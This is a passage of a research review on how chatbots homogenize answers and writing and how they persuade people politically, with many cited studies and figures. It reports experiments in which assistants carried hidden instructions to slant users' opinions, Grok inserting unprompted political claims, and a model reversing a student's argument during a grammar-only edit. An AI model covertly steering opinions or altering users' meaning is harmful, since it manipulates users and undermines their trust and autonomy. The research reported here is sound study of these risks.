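Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured how much each system's own answers vary. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and several small open ones, to write about well-known members of six professions and to prove nine mathematical statements. In ten attempts at proving that there are infinitely many primes, the models whose results they show gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have documented at least 200. Ten answers about a profession contained an average of two to four different valid names, depending on the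 model. Together, the ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession, though those lists probably include many people who are not well known.

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which ordinary prompts bring out, from latent diversity, which appears when a researcher keeps asking and rules out every earlier answer. In the worst case, accessible diversity was 1% of latent diversity. In public debate, a chatbot might be able to produce a trade union's objection to a pension reform on request, yet never offer it to someone who doesn't know to ask.

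### How the baseline can decide the result

In the best-known study in this field, *Artificial Hivemind*, similarity scores varied widely depending on which answers were compared. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers and give related texts similar lists. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2.

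Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that almost any two texts on the same subject look similar when compared with random pairs. As a stricter baseline, they used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

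The same problem affects the Vendi score. If four equally common framings are different but have a pairwise embedding similarity of 0.7, the score is about 2.2 instead of 4.

Neither study compared the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might often give this answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that most came from language models.

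Other studies compare models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how people express emotions correlated at 0.72 with other models' ratings but only 0.47 with human ratings. These results suggest that convergence is not just an effect of asking everyone the same question.

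A human baseline can still be too demanding. The Times and the Boston Review invited their contributors, and editors usually look for people who will disagree, so nine readers chosen at random might repeat one another more often than those contributors did.

Wright and colleagues' web baseline has a different weakness, which is that few people read 40 web pages on a topic. The search results averaged an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, about 19% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the best model. But someone who asks GPT-5 may well meet more claims than someone who opens only the first search result. The comparison is fairer for a whole population, because different readers open different pages.

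The best baseline is whatever the AI system replaces, such as letters to parliament that people wrote without AI, or the pages voters used to read for election information.

### Variety that should not count

Embeddings can mix up style and content. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI essays on the same topics. With an embedding designed to capture meaning, the human essays had a Vendi score of 89.0 and the AI essays 83.8. With one designed to capture style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.6. A researcher who used only the style embedding could report that AI had halved diversity, when the essays differed mostly in style. The result from the meaning embedding isn't conclusive either, because the variety of topics in both sets could hide a difference in arguments.

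*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgment on 90 pairs of answers rated by eight annotators. The embedding similarity of whole answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the annotators' ratings of shared meaning, and matching the answers sentence by sentence raised it to 0.61. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that in mathematics, common measures, including embedding distance, also fail to capture differences in how models approach a problem when those differences go beyond the surface.

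Falsehoods can also raise a diversity score. When Kirsten and colleagues pressed one small Qwen model for new names, 71% of its answers were invalid, and it also listed Aristotle as a woman philosopher. The researchers removed such answers, but Wright and colleagues' measure counts claims without checking whether they are true, so a chatbot could raise its score by inventing pension statistics. Wright and colleagues found that small models scored higher than large ones. They suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves, but false claims might also partly explain the difference.

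Some of the variety in AI answers is due to chance. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) extracted opinions from models' answers to 100 real questions and split answers produced under the same conditions into random halves. About 30% of the opinion groups in one half had no close match in the other. A difference of that size between two systems may be due to chance alone, so a study should measure the chance difference and subtract it.

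Measured diversity also depends on how metaphors are counted, because some of the 750 answers about time offered several. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 when they counted every metaphor, but 1.9 among answers that gave only one. The first figure suits a user who reads the whole list, and the second suits one who wants a single line for a speech.

No single prompt can represent all use. Responses about time, the main example in *Artificial Hivemind*, were among the least diverse across the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Real users also mention their circumstances, ask follow-up questions and write in many languages, so even 200 prompts in one language can leave out a great deal. Wright and colleagues found that, for five of eight countries, models' claims about local people and events reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language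 one. They found the reverse for none. Responses can therefore have a high effective number and still be dominated by majority ways of thinking, as Abiri and Towfigh describe.

### Whether newer models do better

Three of the studies allow a comparison over time.

| Study | Models tested | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 27 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI models, released from late 2022 to 2025 | Newer models make more distinct claims, except in the Qwen family |
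| Schaeffer and colleagues | 15 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | A model's answers to one request are about as alike as in *Artificial Hivemind*, with an average similarity of 0.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 18 models, 15 of them from five families with releases in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Each model's answers grow more alike, while different models grow less alike on most measures that changed |

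These findings can all be true, because Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different prompts, while the other two teams compared repeated answers to the same prompt. A newer model might vary its answers more depending on how a person asks, yet give nearly the same answer to everyone who asks in the same way.

The growing differences between models offer only limited reassurance, because many of the 25 measures that Qiu and colleagues used concern form, such as headings or stock closing phrases. They also scored how similar answers from different models are, relative to answers from the same model. A score of 1 means that switching models makes no difference, and 0 means that answers from two models are as different as random pairs. The score was 0.10 for closing phrases but 0.81 for content matched sentence by sentence. So someone who switches chatbots will notice a new style but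 probably read much the same points.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the trend may have changed.

### Remedies

Retrieval, which gives a model documents to draw on as it answers, is among the best-supported ways to make its answers more diverse. In Wright and colleagues' data, it raised the effective number of claims by about 656, from an average of 940. But the gain depends on the documents. Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, and topics about the US gained more than topics about many other countries. The benefit could also disappear if AI-written pages fill the web.

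Findings on prompting seem to conflict. Yao found that telling models to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Kim and colleagues found that when they asked a model for a varied set of essays, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of its main arguments were unique within the set.

This is probably because Kim and colleagues requested all the essays at once, so the model could avoid repeating what it had already written, while Yao's models answered each time without access to their other answers. A general instruction to be diverse therefore does little for thousands of people who each ask once, but a request for several different arguments can help each of them.

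Even then, a typical model's varied essays covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 74%, including 98% of the arguments that several people had made but 68% of those that only one person had made. Between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments in the Times debates matched nothing a human contributor wrote. Some of these may be good new arguments, but Kim and colleagues did not assess their quality.

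When Yao gave the model 20 personas, such as an elementary school teacher, the spread of opinions increased about 2.5 times as much as with the best of the simpler methods. Adding age, race and location did not consistently increase diversity and sometimes reduced it. Personas suit simulated surveys better than everyday use, because a citizen who asks about pensions may not want an answer written from a teacher's point of view.

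Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. By one embedding measure, the diversity of the pooled answers nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. A company that reported only the first measure could claim a large improvement while offering its users hardly any new ideas.

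Training is the least certain remedy. Jiang and colleagues argue that it could preserve variety without users having to do anything, but they don't show that any change in training reduces convergence, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Current training may even add to the problem. When Qiu and colleagues followed two models through the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, the later stages generally made answers more similar in meaning. This fits the view of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that alignment contributes to homogenization.

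Kim and colleagues found a possible reason in the automatic judges that developers use to score answers during training and testing. They compared essays making arguments that others shared with essays making unique ones. All six judges favoured the shared arguments, though one of the twelve comparisons could have been due to chance. With human-written essays, Skywork-Reward-V2, a judge trained on human preferences, favoured the shared argument in 75% of debates. Training a model to score well with such a judge would probably produce more of the common arguments, so a training method meant to increase diversity may first need a different judge.

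## Measure changes in what people write and think

Similar answers from chatbots narrow public debate only if they make what people write and believe more alike. Researchers use "homogenization" for at least four such changes, in which people's wording, text structure, ideas or opinions become more similar. Two letters to parliament about the invented pension reform illustrate how these changes differ.

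| What converges | In the two letters | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Both call the reform "a delicate balance" | Share of phrases that texts have in common, in samples of equal size |
| Structure | Both give a problem, two objections and a compromise | Variance between writers in features such as cohesion or depth of argument |
| Ideas | Both argue that manual workers wear out sooner | Effective number of distinct claims |
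| Opinions | Both writers oppose the reform | Spread of answers to a private survey, before and after people use AI |

None of these changes implies the next. Two writers can both call the reform "a delicate balance", one to praise it and the other to mock it. Letters with the same outline can raise different objections. Two people who agree that manual workers wear out sooner may still vote differently because one worries more about the cost.

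### Experiments on writing with AI

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to praise or criticize social media. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. The opinions in their posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, but their answers to a survey later in the session moved by only about 0.2. Measuring only the posts would probably have overestimated how far people had changed their minds.

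This experiment shows a shift in opinion, which is not the same as convergence. If everyone used the same slanted assistant and moved by the same amount, the average opinion would change but people would differ as much as before. If half the country used one assistant and half used the other, opinions might even move apart. A study of convergence therefore has to report the spread of opinions as well as the average.

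Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether writing with a language model makes people's essays more alike. They had 38 writers produce 300 essays on ten topics, either alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text. The average overlap between essays' key points, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3, and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The GPT-3 result was not significantly different from writing alone. Under one way of grouping the key points, the share of unique ones fell from 94% to 88% with InstructGPT. The sentences people typed themselves were as varied with InstructGPT as without it, so the convergence came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied.

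AI suggestions can influence the sentences people write themselves, and counting who typed each sentence would miss this influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combines interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then elaborated on them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

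Newer experiments use more capable models. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

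The finding about neutrality is weaker than it sounds because, although access to the model was random, people chose how much to use it. Those without a firm view on money may have let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the control group would have avoided this problem.

A second study by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem because people and models revised the same drafts. The drafts came from 86 students who wrote essays on self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models replaced far more words than the students had, and their edits moved the essays' embeddings in the same direction. Some of this shift may reflect a more formal style, but some edits clearly changed the meaning. One student had argued that America was not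 ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the reason no longer supported the conclusion.

AI does not always make writing more neutral. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on each person's numerical rating, notes or own paragraph. People could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own writing.

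About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On a 100-point scale, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The models' input may explain why this result differs from Abdulhai and colleagues'. A model given an open question about money can weigh both sides, while the input in the British study indicated which side to argue.

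The readers' ratings of the writers were also more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. AI raised perceived confidence by 18 points for writers who had seemed unsure, but by less than three points for those who had seemed confident. Citizens learn what others think partly by reading what they write, so AI-assisted letters could make the public look more certain and more uniform than it is, even if nobody's opinion changes. Warning people about such distortions did not make them edit more or change which version they preferred.

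AI can also make texts more alike in some features and less alike in others. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5 mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays in three ways. They added 1,375 essays written entirely by AI and had GPT-5 score all 6,875 essays, including the originals. The table shows how the variance between essays changed from the students' originals.

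| Feature | Asked to improve the essay | Asked to strengthen the argument | Asked to rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The loss of variance in cohesion is partly good, because badly organized essays caught up with the rest. When asked simply to improve the essays, the model raised the weakest third from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the strongest third from 3.5 to 4.1.

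The last row measures how much the essays differed in their handling of several viewpoints. It doesn't show that students' ideas became more diverse, because every essay could have drawn on the same few viewpoints. The study also provides little evidence about student thinking, because no student used AI in it. One OpenAI model rewrote existing essays and another graded them.

### Texts in circulation

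Experiments cannot show whether published writing as a whole has changed. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for such a change in an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. The variance of writing complexity fell after ChatGPT's release in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. It usually fell too when the researchers had three models polish older stories and abstracts. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%, although Llama 3's grammar edits seemed to increase the variance in the abstracts.

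The link between these trends and AI use is less certain. Past levels of AI-written text helped predict the variance of abstracts and Reddit stories, but not of news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the analysis used up to 20 months of earlier values to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of the similarity scores between original and AI-polished texts were above 0.95, and concluded that polishing preserves the core content. This does not contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, because a similarity score covers a whole text and can stay high even if a model reverses the meaning of one crucial sentence.

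Evidence from scientific papers is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years. The amount of phrasing that papers shared began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level in 2026. Words associated with AI peaked around 2024 and then faded, perhaps because authors learned to avoid them. Researchers whose data ended in 2024 could easily have mistaken a temporary rise for lasting homogenization.

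Peer reviews show a change in substance as well as style. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where a detection tool had classified 21% of reviews as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review. Scores were a point higher on average in the AI reviews, which also put less weight on clarity and significance. Differences in the papers' quality can't explain these results, because the comparison was between reviews of the same paper, but differences between reviewers might, since lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

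### When similarity measures length

Some apparent homogenization is a side effect of changes in text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined a result from Liu's earlier work. That study had found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release, relative to the previous trend, while liberals' comments on another forum changed much less. The earlier study measured similarity with embeddings from a model that had not been trained to measure it.

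Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to several lengths. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, although the authors and topics were the same. This increase was eight times the reported effect. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Measured similarity therefore fell until about the time ChatGPT arrived and then levelled off, which looked like a break in the trend.

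To test how much of the result could be due to comment length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis. The replacements kept nothing of the original topics, authors or dates, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. With length held constant, the remaining difference was not significant.

The same problem appeared on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for the opposite reason. Answers on some technical forums became longer after ChatGPT's release, so the uncorrected measure showed homogenization. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization with embeddings. Twelve of these studies compare different periods, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the twelve had adjusted the similarity scores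 for length.

News that many people discuss at once can also mislead researchers, because embeddings reflect what a text is about. Comments on the Reddit forums became more alike during major political events, and the largest jump on the liberal forum came in the week of 7 October 2023.

Randomized experiments are less vulnerable. Liu and Shu re-analysed an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave some people an AI-generated idea for a short story. Stories written with these ideas were still more alike than unaided ones under all three embedding models. But a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the rest, reversed the result. Researchers should therefore report results with and without such corrections, alongside the result that text length alone would produce.

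### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Convergence can also affect which questions people choose. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They placed papers in an embedding space and measured the diameter of the area that a sample covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another.

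Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers toward subjects with plenty of data and away from those with little.

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding papers on popular topics displaces other topics only if scientists give up other work to write them. Most of the AI papers also used older methods, such as neural networks that classify images, so they provide little evidence about what happens when everyone consults similar chatbots. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

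### Code that looks alike but works differently

Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because two programs can use different names for everything and still solve a problem the same way. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026.

The choice of random "seed" is one example of convergence. Many of these programs set a seed, an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, just over 40% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 92% did.

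Burtch then compared the syntax of programs within each contest, the code equivalent of wording, by counting short code fragments. To compare their approaches, Burtch used an embedding designed to find code that does similar jobs. Syntax became more alike after ChatGPT's release, with variable names and data-loading routines converging. Approach showed no significant change, and the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

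Burtch's explanation is that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI's defaults. This would apply to politics as well. If someone tells a chatbot which objection to raise against a pension reform, the letter may contain stock phrases but will keep that objection. If they ask only for "a letter against the reform", the AI chooses the objection too.

The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that syntax converged. After ChatGPT's release, the average syntactic distance between programs fell by an extra 0.0017 a month. For approach, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so a fall as large as the one in syntax is still possible. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this association was about half as strong as the one for syntax. Kaggle contestants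 also have a reason to try something different because they are competing, and people writing to parliament may not have that reason.

### How a small effect could grow

Developers train new models partly on text that people wrote with the help of older models. If each round makes people and models slightly more alike, the effect might grow. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) examines this loop with a mathematical model of writing style.

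In their model, each writer i has a current style pᵢ and a preferred style rᵢ, and the AI has a style q. Each style is a set of frequencies, such as how often certain words or constructions appear. The styles change in every round:

new pᵢ = (1 − a)pᵢ + a[(1 − c)rᵢ + cq]

new q = bq + (1 − b) × (average of the writers' new styles)

Here, a is how quickly writers adapt, c is how strongly they conform to the AI, and b is how much of its old style the AI keeps after retraining. The average can give some writers more weight than others.

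Suppose Ana prefers to use the first person in 80% of sentences and Ben in 20%, while the AI uses it in 30%. Both writers have a conformity of 0.2, so each gives 80% weight to their own preference and 20% to the AI's style.

1. If the AI never changes, Ana settles at 70% and Ben at 22%. The gap between them falls from 60 percentage points to 48.
2. If developers keep retraining the AI on both writers' texts, with equal weight, it drifts to 50%. Ana settles at 74% and Ben at 26%, so the gap is still 48 points.
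3. If each writer has a personal AI that learns only from that writer, Ana returns to 80% and Ben to 20%.

If everyone conforms equally, retraining therefore doesn't reduce diversity any further and only changes the style that people move toward. The loss of diversity would grow only if something else changed, most likely people's preferences.

Thejaswi and colleagues hold preferences fixed. If each generation of writers instead grew up preferring the styles that the previous generation settled on, the gap would be multiplied by 1 − c every generation, where c is the conformity. Even with a conformity of 0.05, ten generations would remove about 40% of the original gap.

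The model also assumes that conformity stays constant and that writers influence one another only through the AI. It covers only style, so applying it to political arguments would require evidence that people adopt an AI's arguments as they adopt its style. In an extension, writers choose how much to conform. They may conform more than is best for the group, because the writer benefits from clear, standard prose, while readers and other writers share the loss of a distinctive voice.

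An experiment could refute the model. Researchers could randomly assign groups of writers to either an AI that never changes or one retrained on the group's own texts. They would estimate each group's conformity in the first few weeks and use it to predict the later differences between writers. The model would be wrong if differences kept shrinking well below the predicted level, or if retraining reduced them further in groups with the same uniform conformity. The researchers would have to fix their estimate of conformity before measuring the later differences, because otherwise they could choose a value to fit almost any result.

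In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, common phrasing increased and then returned to its old level, which already seems hard to reconcile with constant conformity. Authors may have conformed less once readers began to recognise AI prose, or newer models may write differently.

### Simulated groups

The style model leaves out the direct influence people have on one another. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements on issues such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models simulated both the people and the AI assistant. In each of seven rounds, a simulated person gave a rating and a short reason, heard from another simulated person and sometimes from the assistant, and then updated its view. Each simulated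 person could remember its last four interactions.

An assistant that agreed or disagreed with its user had more influence when it knew the user's profile. A neutral assistant had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because like-minded people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

These results are weak evidence about real people. Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that language models tend to flatten the differences between social groups that a study of homogenization needs to measure. The simulated people may also be unusually receptive to text from another language model. Running 50,000 discussions reduces random error, but not error caused by simulated people behaving differently from real ones. Grisold and Schneider present their findings only as hypotheses. Researchers could test the hypothesis about neutral assistants by giving the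 same assistant to like-minded and mixed groups of real people, and surveying each person privately before the discussion and some weeks after it.

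## Measure persuasion and the hardening of beliefs

Researchers have run many experiments on whether people change their political views after talking to an AI system. Persuasion and hardening need separate measures. Persuasion moves someone's view toward a particular side, while hardening makes someone less likely to revise the view they already hold. Neither is necessarily harmful. A citizen who changes position because a chatbot supplied a true and relevant fact has deliberated well, and some views are supported well enough to hold firmly.

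### How a persuasion experiment works

Most studies of persuasion follow the same steps.

1. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, often from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each participant either to a conversation with an AI that argues for one side or to a control condition.
3. Participants rate the statement again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings.
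4. Some studies ask again weeks later to see how much of the effect remains.

The choice of control group can change the measured effect severalfold. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking to GPT-4o moved opinion about 10 points further than having no persuasive conversation, but only 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The smaller figure is more relevant to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet, because the larger one assumes the campaign would otherwise do nothing.

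Comparisons with humans raise a similar problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a chat could last more than eight minutes, so the chatbot had more time to persuade.

How large an effect looks also depends on the scale used to report it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect of one persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they treated one of their questions as a ballot, the conversation moved 21% of the votes, presumably because many people were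 close to the line between neutrality and support.

### What the largest experiments found

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, collecting 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Nineteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

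The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Asking for facts and evidence, not just persuasiveness | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

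The third method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so the leading companies' safeguards would not stop a campaign from using it.

Making the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, according to an automated check that the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers' work. Compared with other instructions, telling the newer GPT-4o to argue with information raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than ten to more than 25 and lowered their accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

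The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of good ones. Assessors should record false beliefs and changes of opinion separately, because a rule that made chatbots more accurate might leave them just as persuasive.

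Lin and colleagues studied support for candidates, who are usually better known than policy proposals. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris, while Harris supporters moved a little over two points toward Trump.

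The effects were larger before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots shifted ratings of candidates by about ten points. In Massachusetts, the effect on opinions about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also reached double digits. People had probably heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump, so new information could change their opinions more.

Most of the models' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. If millions of voters used such chatbots to research candidates, they could pick up more false claims supporting one side than the other without anyone intending it.

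Vargiu and Nai conclude that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That comparison is shaky because a three-point rise in someone's rating of a candidate may not change their vote. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and some may have changed their answers to fit what they guessed the researchers were looking for.

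Later studies suggest the effects go beyond survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI systems with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the same research, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462*. The advantage applies to text conversations, whereas canvassers usually work face to face or by phone.

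### Whether personalization makes AI more persuasive

A chatbot could in principle choose a different argument for every voter. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. New Atlas reported in 2024 that GPT-4 was better than the average human at changing minds, and that its advantage grew when it knew more about the person.

Larger and later studies found that tailoring messages to the reader had a much smaller effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, the most elaborate using people's opinions, reasons, demographics and party affiliation. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.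 Their sample was large enough to detect a gain of half a point, so they probably did not miss a large one.

These experiments tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it is given facts about a stranger. A real assistant may have helped the same person for months, and people may trust it more as a result. Testing whether they do requires a much longer experiment.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

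In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could slant its chatbot in ways that are much harder to notice, and Velez and colleagues tested how well that would work.

The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use an assistant built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Many participants brought over their preferences from the assistants they already used. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had a normal assistant, and one of them ended the eight weeks with a single, openly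 persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments shifted about 1% of votes on the hypothetical ballot, a result that could be due to chance.

The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of users in the group never saw a mention. The figures were this low even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the app when they saw how few people the arguments were reaching.

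The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of why they had less effect than the open conversation. The share of people who received the intended argument was 51 percentage points higher in the slanted group. Dividing that group's overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received the argument, which is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

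The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people might have received a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14. This estimate is less reliable because these people were not a random group.

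The slant was also a commercial disadvantage, because users of the slanted assistant were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them.

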